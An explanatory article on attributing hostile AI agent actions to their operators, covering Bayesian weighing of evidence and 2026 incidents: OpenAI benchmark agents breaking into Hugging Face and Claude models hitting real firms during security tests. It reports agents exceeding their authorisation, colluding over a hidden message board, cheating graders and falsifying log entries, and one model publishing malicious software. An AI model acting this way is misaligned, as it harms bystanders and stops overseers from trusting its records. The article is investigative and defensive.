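# Forensic evidence for tracing an AI system's hostile action to its operators

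## What an investigator has to establish

Attribution is the reasoned judgement that a particular party was responsible for an act. Investigators of attacks on computer networks have traditionally tried to identify the person at the keyboard and whoever that person was working for. AI systems that act over many steps without a person approving each one make this harder, because an attack can now come from a state's own system even though nobody in that state wanted it.

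Suppose the control room of a regional power grid loses contact with forty substations one night. Engineers find an AI agent (an AI model given tools and run in a loop so that it can act over many steps) on the grid's servers. Within days, a rival state admits that the agent belongs to its military cyber command. Its foreign minister says that officers sent the agent to map the network, that nobody told it to switch anything off, and that the blackout was an accident. The victim's government has to decide whether to believe this. The difficulty has arisen in practice. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an intruder that turned out to be an OpenAI agent that had escaped from its test environment, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

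### From the artifact to the order

Investigators work backwards from an artifact to the system that left it, then to a deployment of that system, to an operator, and finally to an order, and they need separate evidence for each step.

Artifacts are the traces of an attack, such as wreckage, files, log entries or network addresses, and the victim usually holds them. The system is the model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. To identify the system, an investigator needs samples of known origin for comparison. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) makes the same point about human intruders: a fingerprint or typing rhythm can identify someone only if there is a database to match it against.

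The deployment is the particular running copy, with its account and its servers. Much of the evidence linking an action to a deployment lies with the provider, the company whose servers run the model and log its use. Chocron and colleagues write that the victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the provider sees the account and its calls to the model but not what the agent did in the outside world. They think investigators can already bridge this gap for a single incident by combining logs, payment trails and legal process, and that the problem is the number of incidents. This view is probably too optimistic for incidents between hostile states, because legal process tends to stop at the border and a military that runs a model on its own machines leaves investigators no outside provider to ask.

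The operator is the person, organisation or state that deploys the system and sets its task. Server leases, payments and staff records can help identify the operator. The order is what the operator told the system to do, and what the people in charge knew and accepted. The best evidence of the order is the transcript, which is the record of the agent's run, including its instructions, reasoning and tool calls. Without a transcript, an investigator can look to written orders, intercepted conversations or an informant.

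Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the human intruder and to the party ultimately responsible, and establishing one does not establish the next. In Lin's invented example, a Chinese citizen in Greece attacks a US Defense Department computer through an elderly woman's computer in Arkansas. The attacker belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Even a photograph of the attacker at the keyboard would not show whether the attack was for private ends, for the gang or for Russia. With an AI agent, there may be no one at the keyboard, and investigators have to trace the attack from the machine to the responsible party through the model and its deployment instead.

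*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lines for autonomous cyber operations. It distinguishes three questions, namely whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and answering one does not settle the others. For NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, the paper treats the first question as resolved, because reused code and overlapping infrastructure pointed to Russian military intelligence, and the other two as undocumented. Its test for deployment is strict because it requires a record of authorisation, and states rarely publish those. Investigators will usually have to infer an order from weaker evidence.

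If the system is acknowledged to be a rival state's, whether that state ordered the action matters less in law than one might expect. Malik and colleagues point to Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state organ counts as the conduct of the state. If a military cyber command fields the system, it therefore makes no difference who or what carried out the act. If the operator is a contractor or a criminal gang, the International Court of Justice asks instead whether the state had effective control of the operation. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the court held that even financing and equipping a group and selecting its targets did not amount to effective control.

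Denying the order may still help the rival politically, though it would bear the burden of proof. Lin imagines a warship that fires on a foreign vessel and whose government blames a rogue captain. That government would have to support its claim, for instance by prosecuting the captain, letting the crew be interviewed, or handing over the ship's orders and message traffic. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be handing over the transcript and deployment logs, and the victim would need a way to check that nobody had edited them.

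### What hangs on the answer

The order matters most for what the victim does next. The research organisation RAND explored this in Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise it ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports the results. Players took the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn they learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but they weren't told who was behind it.

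Attribution dominated the discussion in all four runs because players favoured a different response for each possible attacker, and those responses excluded one another. If China had launched the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the situation called for fast cooperation with China to lock down networks, which is hard to combine with mobilising against China. Players asked for a reliable way to trace an agent's origin or owner, and for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

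The exercise has limits as evidence. Smith and colleagues report that 33 of the 50 players were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. The players also never had to solve the attribution problem, because they learned from the script in the second turn, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercise is therefore informative about what decision-makers would want to know, but provides little evidence about whether anyone could find it out in a week.

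### Five explanations

"Accident or attack" is too coarse a choice for an investigator. If the system and its operator are known, at least five explanations of the grid attack remain:

- **Ordered.** The operator told the agent to cut the power.
- **Approved in broad terms.** The operator gave the agent a wide aim, such as weakening the grid, and knowingly accepted attacks of this kind without choosing this one.
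- **Malfunction.** A fault or a wrong setting made the agent act outside its task, for example because a stopping condition failed.
- **Misaligned action.** The agent worked as built but pursued a goal, or chose a means, that the operator did not intend.
- **Hijacking by a third party.** Someone else took over the agent, perhaps by planting instructions in a file that it would read.

An attack is directed if the operator ordered it or knowingly approved it. In the other three cases it is not, although the operator may still have been reckless.

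Broad approval is the difficult case on the list. Lin notes that leaders of decentralised organisations often state an intent and leave the execution to subordinates, who may then do more than the leader wanted. Responsibility then spreads unclearly over several people. An agent with a loosely worded task is much like such a subordinate. Liability also depends on how much the commander knew. Malik and colleagues cite the *Blaškić* appeal at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, where the judges held that awareness of just any risk, however low, was not enough to make a superior criminally liable. On that reasoning, knowing that an agent *could* black out a city is different from having information that it was about to. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a wider standard for military commanders, covering what they "should have known", so the question remains open under that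 statute.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Investigators have five main kinds of evidence for telling these explanations apart:

- Hardware and software can reveal what a system was able to do. A recovered drone that cannot receive remote commands, for instance, very probably flew autonomously, as Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out.
- Intercepts of conversations and messages come closest to the order itself.
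- Behaviour, such as reactions faster than any human's, bears on whether a person was steering.
- Model provenance, the history of who built and modified a model, leads back towards a developer and an operator. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, expects this trail to be good early on and to fade as an agent acquires servers of its own.
- Operational pattern covers the choice of targets, the timing, the money and the control servers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that such clues will survive even where AI does most of the hacking. Technical clues may get worse, since human attackers leave fewer of them, different groups share the same tools, and an AI can imitate another group's style.

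None of this settles much until someone asks how probable the same evidence would be if a different explanation were true. Kallenborn's discussion of drones contains a good example. A specialised AI chip in a drone proves little about autonomy, because drones under human control may carry one to help with guidance. The absence of such a chip is strong evidence that the drone could not act autonomously. (Even proof of autonomy would leave the order open. Somebody may have launched an autonomous weapon precisely so that it would attack.)

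The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if ordered) ÷ P(evidence if not ordered)

In the grid case, suppose an investigator starts at even odds that somebody ordered the blackout. Analysts then match the agent to a model that the rival's cyber command uses. The match helps establish the system link, but the rival's agent would contain the rival's model with or without an order, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of an order stays at 50%.

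Next, the victim's intelligence service intercepts a call in which two officers of the cyber command ask each other why the agent is cutting the power. Suppose that such a call would turn up in 40% of cases without an order and in 5% of cases with one. The 5% allows for officers who didn't know about the order, or who knew that someone was listening and staged the conversation. The call is eight times as probable without an order, so the odds that the attack was ordered become 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. Equivalently, out of 100 ordered attacks and 100 unordered ones, the call would turn up in 5 ordered and 40 unordered attacks, and 5 out of 45 is about 11%.

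The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. After the same call, an analyst who began at 80%, perhaps because the two states were close to war, would end at 33%, and one who began at 20% would end at 3%. Real analysts have no file of 200 such crises to count, so their inputs are rough guesses. The calculation is still useful for finding out whether two analysts disagree about the rival in general or about this call.

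The 11% also does not clear the rival, because "not ordered" here includes approval in broad terms. Officers who had approved attacks on the grid in general could well be surprised by the scale of this one, so the call is strong evidence against a specific order but hardly any evidence against broad approval.

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer when pieces of evidence depend on one another. A second intercepted call, between two other officers, might on its own also be eight times as probable without an order. Multiplying both ratios gives odds of 1 to 64, or a chance of about 1.5%. That is correct only if the calls are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that the first doesn't change the probability of the second. Here the first call clearly makes the second more probable, since all four officers may have got their news from the same duty desk, or the rival may have staged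 the first call and would then probably stage another. The second ratio therefore has to compare how probable the second call is *given the first*. If that is 90% with an order and 90% without one, the ratio is 1, and the chance of an order stays at 11%. The same mistake is possible when several security companies name the same culprit after studying the same malware sample.

### Probability and confidence

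Intelligence agencies mostly report such judgements in words. The US standard comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, ties each expression to a band of probability:

| Expression | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
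| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses and to distinguish what they collected from what they assume. It treats confidence separately from probability. A confidence level (high, moderate or low) describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, and analysts must not state it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

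One attribution case contains several judgements of uneven quality. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) describes attribution as a series of judgements, including who the likely perpetrator was and whether a foreign government ordered or led the operation. In the assessment it accompanied, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign. They also agreed that he had hoped to help Donald Trump win, but the NSA had only moderate confidence in that judgement.

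In practice, probability and confidence are harder to separate. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, complains that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels and that agencies disagreed about the criteria. It calls the two distinct but related, and illustrates this with an invented forecast in which analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement. The paper reasonably calls this nonsensical, since analysts with such a poor basis should not have been nearly certain.

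The grid case has the same problem. An 11% chance of an order is reported as "very unlikely". The 5% already accounts for the possibility that the officers were acting, so that possibility is not a reason to add "low confidence". An analyst who suspected acting more strongly should have made the 5% higher. The confidence level should express how well founded the 5% and the 40% are, and one overheard call gives little basis for either.

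## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A week later, Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out together that the agents were OpenAI's. By late August, outside researchers had analysed enough of the agents' transcripts to conclude that the agents had gone beyond their instructions. Parts of both the victim's and the operator's records are now public, so readers can check how far the victim's evidence alone would have led towards the operator.

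### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent framework that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The framework looked like one built for security research, but Hugging Face did not know which model it used. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the case to law enforcement.

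Hugging Face's main evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. It used its own AI agents to read the log, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysts first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines without sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

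A fuller technical timeline followed on 27 July. According to its summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had worked from a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for a different security test. While pushing the intruder out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them to its own. Victims rarely obtain any of an attacker's own records. Hugging Face presents its account of the motive as an inference, so the logs probably did not contain the agents' task.

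The judgement that an AI system chose the actions looks sound. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the intruder kept replacing failed approaches with new ones faster than people could. Ordinary malware can act as quickly, but it doesn't usually invent a new approach when one fails.

Hugging Face was less successful at identifying the kind of model involved. It considered a jailbroken hosted model and an open-weight model without safeguards, but a developer was actually testing its own models with reduced safeguards. The omission mattered because both of Hugging Face's possibilities suggest a human attacker who deliberately used a model against a target. The security-research harness was weak evidence of a test, since attackers use security-research tools too.

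### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. That date comes from OpenAI's August technical report; *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by the company. The enquiry is weak evidence that OpenAI's security staff did not know whose agents were responsible, because an operator that knew its agents were responsible might have sent the same message to learn how much Hugging Face knew.

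OpenAI had already missed several signs of trouble in its own tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent that was supposed to work in isolation exchanging messages with others, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server for software packages. They took it offline, a rebuilt server replaced it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that agents were communicating with one another, or what this meant.

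At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests inside the company's research network. The alert did not concern Hugging Face, but responders traced the requests to ExploitGym agents and found that agents had been storing files, including credentials for Hugging Face, in an account on an outside service.

On 20 July the responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already disabled and replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. It also reported that its own investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

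This depended a good deal on luck. The agents' activity in OpenAI's own network played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so they could have completed that attack without triggering the alert of 19 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but the team needed Hugging Face's reply to connect it with the intrusion. Operators may also not search until somebody gives them a reason to. Anthropic, for example, began to search its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure.

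### How much the matches proved

The two companies had three things in common: the credentials, the outside account and the hostname. Each has possible innocent explanations.

The credentials' value as evidence depends on why Hugging Face had rotated them. The company had begun a broad precautionary rotation, so a rotated credential was not necessarily stolen. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the precautionary rotation would have covered these two credentials even if OpenAI's agents had nothing to do with the intrusion. If the agents were the intruder, Hugging Face would almost certainly have rotated both credentials. The likelihood ratio in favor of the agents being the intruder is then only a little over 3.

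OpenAI interprets the match more strongly, as evidence that Hugging Face had detected the theft of these same credentials. If an unrelated intruder had a 1 in 50 chance of stealing the same two, the ratio rises to about 50. These figures are invented, but they show why an investigator should ask Hugging Face why it rotated the credentials before treating the match as decisive.

The strength of the match also depends on what kind of credentials they were. Early on, the agents collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, where others could have found them too. Later they took secrets from inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's report doesn't specify which kind the two credentials were. A match on an internal secret would be much stronger evidence, although the agents also left some of those secrets in public places.

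The outside account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The user's credentials had leaked, and the agents used the account from 9 to 13 July to store tools and stolen data. Tracing the account to its registered owner would have implicated a bystander. The account is still excellent evidence for linking two investigations, because two unrelated attackers would very rarely choose the same account in the same week, even if both had its credentials.

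Only the hostname pointed to a named company. Its weight as evidence depends on where Hugging Face saw it. OpenAI is a customer, so its servers have ordinary reasons to appear in Hugging Face's traffic logs. The name of an internal OpenAI server in the intruder's own files would be much harder to explain. A forger could have planted the name to frame OpenAI, but would first have had to learn it. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or in which records.

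Multiplying three likelihood ratios would overstate the strength of the evidence, because the matches may all have the same source. OpenAI found the credentials in files from the shared account, and the agents also used that account for material aimed at the package server, so Hugging Face may have found the hostname there too. If a second intruder had been using the account, all three matches could have appeared together. It is better to treat them as one strong finding, which justified a search of OpenAI's internal records.

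Those records show OpenAI's agents carrying out the intrusion, which settled whose agents they were. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found agents in OpenAI's transcripts noticing that their Hugging Face keys had stopped working. This is more convincing than a shared file, because the victim changed something at a known time and the effect showed up in the suspect's records. A victim could also make such a change specifically to trace an intruder, which is the idea behind the canary protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose.

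### What the victim could have concluded alone

If OpenAI had never called, Hugging Face would have had plenty of artifacts and a good case that an AI agent had produced them, but it would have struggled with every later step.

Investigators outside OpenAI could hardly have identified the main model from the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so outsiders had no samples of it for comparison. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, though with more safeguards than in the test. Investigators also had no independent provider to ask, since OpenAI was both the provider and the operator.

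The infrastructure used in the intrusion led mostly to uninvolved third parties. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and one for storage. The agents had also passed data through public web tools. Hugging Face or the police could have asked these services for their logs and might eventually have traced the connections back to OpenAI. This would have been slower than a phone call and required several companies to cooperate and to have kept the right records.

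If Hugging Face already had the hostname on 17 July, when OpenAI wrote as a worried customer, the two companies could perhaps have solved the case three days earlier by exchanging technical details, because OpenAI would have recognised its own server at once.

The agents' choice of targets was a fairly good clue to their motive. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. A thief looking for money or trade secrets would probably have chosen other targets. In its timeline of 27 July, Hugging Face concluded that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to a test. But OpenAI had already published that explanation and was contributing to Hugging Face's analysis, so it's hard to know how confident Hugging Face would have been without OpenAI's help.

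Fortune (2026) quotes Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. This caution is good evidence against an attempt at sabotage that weekend, but very little evidence against espionage or preparations for later sabotage, since a spy also has reasons not to break anything.

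Hugging Face could probably have concluded on its own that somebody with a capable AI system and an interest in cybersecurity benchmarks had attacked it. The hostname would also have given it OpenAI as a lead. But it could not have found out whether a person had ordered the attack, because an employee who wanted a better benchmark score and told an agent to get the answers by any means could have left much the same traces.

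### What the agents left in public

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) is a partial test of what an outsider could learn from artifacts alone. HiddenLayer, a security company, found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data, and it retrieved 510 of the 544 files it listed. The upload times span about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, or 8% of the roughly 108-hour campaign. The analysts had no access to private systems and examined the files without running them.

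The tools revealed little about who had built them. Analysts usually judge an attacker by the best tool they can find, assuming that only a skilled group could have made it. This collection included both competently built encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials, all from the same operation on the same day. HiddenLayer concluded that the quality of a single tool no longer indicates how capable its maker is. Analysts therefore lose a traditional way to narrow down suspects, such as ruling out criminals because only a state could have written the code.

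The tools were not much better evidence of purpose. Some searched for far more than test answers, listing everything in a cloud account, looking into stored backups and trying to open a database. The analysts also couldn't determine the purpose of a change to a software image. According to HiddenLayer, nothing in the files themselves distinguished this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

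That conclusion is right about the toolkit but slightly too pessimistic about the collection as a whole. HiddenLayer also found a tool that searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the benchmark suite and the group behind its grading service, as well as copied files from an earlier security evaluation. Such searches are much more likely if the intruder was trying to pass a test. They don't rule out other aims, though, and HiddenLayer knew OpenAI's explanation before it published. An analyst who saw the same files on 12 July might have thought the sweep of the cloud account was the main operation and the benchmark searches a side interest.

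The files also gave a misleading picture of the attacker. They showed the same credential routine written at least three times, and filenames guessed one by one when a directory listing would have supplied them. HiddenLayer described an immensely capable actor with limited memory and no coherent strategy. It said that several instances running in parallel might be the cause, but it could not tell from the artifacts. OpenAI's internal records later showed that hundreds of agents had taken part. Counting attackers by their habits would have misled an investigator here, because many agents running on the same model can look like a single actor with a poor memory.

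HiddenLayer bases its confidence in the files' origin on having collected them itself, because examining their contents could not prove where they came from.

### The investigation inside OpenAI

Determining whether anyone had ordered the intrusion required the transcripts, which OpenAI held. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 30 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August.

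About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately reportedly found one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

There is fairly strong evidence that no one ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face. As far as the researchers could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks. Their instructions were to use one specified vulnerability in a test program, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Agents often recognised that they were going beyond these instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks would be surprising if an operator had secretly told the agents to attack. The researchers also saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part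 of its task.

Of the five explanations for the grid attack, two apply to this intrusion. It was a misaligned action, and malfunction contributed to it. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with apparently impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

Both companies had said in July that the agents wanted the test's answers. The transcripts showed that this was only partly right, although the artifacts had supported a good inference that the agents were cheating on a test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. About 60% were mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, and about 30% in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not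 check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap. Still, many agents already had what they believed to be the right answer and feared that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it.

The agents in this attack gave one another many orders. Some assigned tasks, told others to hold off, set deadlines and vetoed proposals. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. Someone who intercepted only these messages would have seen something like a chain of command and could easily have assumed that a human was at the top. Orders among agents are therefore poor evidence of an order from the operator. An investigator has to find out how the agent at the top got its goal.

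OpenAI set the period that the researchers could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report other than a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

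The seven questions in the agreed scope covered the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents, and the influence of the benchmark. None covered what OpenAI's staff had known or what risks they had accepted, which matters for responsibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", and the instructions and transcripts support this. Whether it was reckless to resume the tests on 7 July is a separate question, on which the public has mainly OpenAI's own account.

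For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After testing this set, they suspected that it was missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own estimate was that it covered roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple text search to find agents that had used the message board and supplied a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

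The researchers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their senders in the transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and a likely sender for six of the other seven. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If a suspect hands over one set of records, other investigators could likewise check it against a random sample from a second set to estimate how much is missing, provided the suspect has not edited both.

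Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made several errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers noticed no lies but could not rule them out. This would be a serious weakness in a dispute between states, and the obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis with an unrelated model, as Hugging Face had done by necessity.

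Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. This was sensible for safety, but it prevented the researchers from rerunning the model to see whether it would behave the same way.

### Logs that an agent can alter

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. The false entries were small tests and easy to spot. They were meant to mislead the benchmark's automated scorer, and there was no sign that they were aimed at human investigators. The researchers looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but they note that these would be harder to detect. They discovered the falsification only on their third visit, after submitting two versions of their report.

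OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That may be compatible with the researchers' finding if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers received. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

The chance that any given entry is false is much less than 7%, since each of these transcripts contains a huge number of entries and very few of them were false. The finding matters because the AI agent itself did the falsifying, so an operator can hand over its records in complete good faith and they can still be wrong. In Lin's warship example, the victim would have to worry only about editing by the government.

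Investigators can deal with part of this problem by comparing records that different parties hold. Hugging Face's logs provide a second account of what the agents did to its systems, and OpenAI could not have edited them. No such check exists for the agents' instructions and private reasoning, which never left OpenAI. The instructions are probably the safest part of a transcript, because they come before the agent has done anything and the researchers found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier entry. An operator who wants outsiders to believe its transcripts should still store copies where its agents cannot reach them. To rule out edits by the operator itself, it would also have to deposit copies with someone else as the transcripts are written.

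### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier thinks the same intrusion would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. He offers no argument for this, and "crisis" may be too strong for an intrusion that exposed credentials, source code and some private data but did not stop any service that people depend on. His comparison is still useful because nearly all of Hugging Face's evidence would have been the same with a Chinese model.

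American investigators could have used the 17,600 actions, the public files and perhaps the hostname of a Chinese server to make a reasonable case for who the operator was. They would also have known that the intruder had copied private source code and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases and internal messaging. Those facts fit espionage at least as well as a test that went out of control. If the company had then explained that its agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark, many officials would have thought this was a bad excuse, although the explanation was largely true in the actual case.

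OpenAI's explanation was easier to accept because the company came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement, shared technical details with the victim, admitted something embarrassing and then let outside researchers read the transcripts. A Chinese company could have done the same, but it might have needed its government's permission, and American officials would have had little trust in reviewers whose access and published findings the company controlled.

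The two companies identified the operator seven days after the intrusion ended, but the independent report on the agents' instructions and reasoning appeared 44 days after it ended, even though the operator was cooperating. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to know within days whether they faced an act of war or a rogue agent. On this timetable, they would have had to choose a response more than a month before such a report reached them.

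## Claude's intrusions during security tests in 2026

Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations during security tests. As far as anyone knows, the victims did not notice, unlike Hugging Face, which detected and announced the attack on it. Anthropic, as the operator, held nearly all the evidence. It began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found intrusions into three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company had reached two of the three and that neither had detected the activity. In August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which its first search had missed.

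### How long nobody noticed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Date of the run | Found | Interval |
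|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | took over a third party's machine and read one person's data | January | August | about 7 months |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copying and changing user records | probably April | 24 July | 3–4 months |
| Internal research model | broke into a company whose network address was close to its target's | probably June | 24 July | 3–8 weeks |
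| Mythos 5 | published malicious software and used the credentials it captured | undisclosed | 24 July | unknown |

Two of the dates are inferences. Anthropic dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April without naming the model, and Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models. The research model's reasoning mentions June 2026 as the apparent date.

These intervals mostly reflect how long it took anyone to look, since a search of 141,006 runs found the first three intrusions within a day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that until then the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected an incident of its own sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test. Mythos 5, which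 was deliberately given internet access for that test, had tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

Other developers had similar accidents. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the same fault in Irregular's environments caused intrusions by a Meta model and an OpenAI model, and that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

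### What the transcripts settled

To an outsider, the Mythos 5 intrusion looked like a crime. Somebody used a disposable email address to register an account with PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems ran it, and the intruder used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. An investigator who also learned that the intruder had tested payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency would probably have concluded that the motive was money.

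The transcript contains a different explanation. The money was for a phone number, which Mythos 5 needed to register an email address and then a PyPI account. The model had read in an exercise document that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI. The aim of publishing a package under that name was to capture the target's credentials. Outsiders could not have worked this out, because the document existed only in the test environment.

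The transcript also contains the instructions, in which Anthropic ordered an attack on a made-up company, told the model that there was no internet access, and set no limits on where it could search. This is good evidence that nobody ordered an attack on the real security company, which Mythos 5 had not yet encountered when it published the package.

The transcript records what the model noticed as well. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the (genuine) security certificates, and went ahead. Opus 4.7 reasoned differently. It recognised that its target was a real website but assumed that the site belonged to the exercise. The victim's logs would look the same under either belief.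 They did contain one possible clue, since Opus 4.7 came across user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. ("CTF" is the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag.)

A transcript is weaker evidence of what a model believed. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that Anthropic researchers had found that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". A transcript also doesn't show what the staff knew. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular was aware of the open connection, but the companies' statements are the only evidence of this available to outsiders.

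### Running the model again

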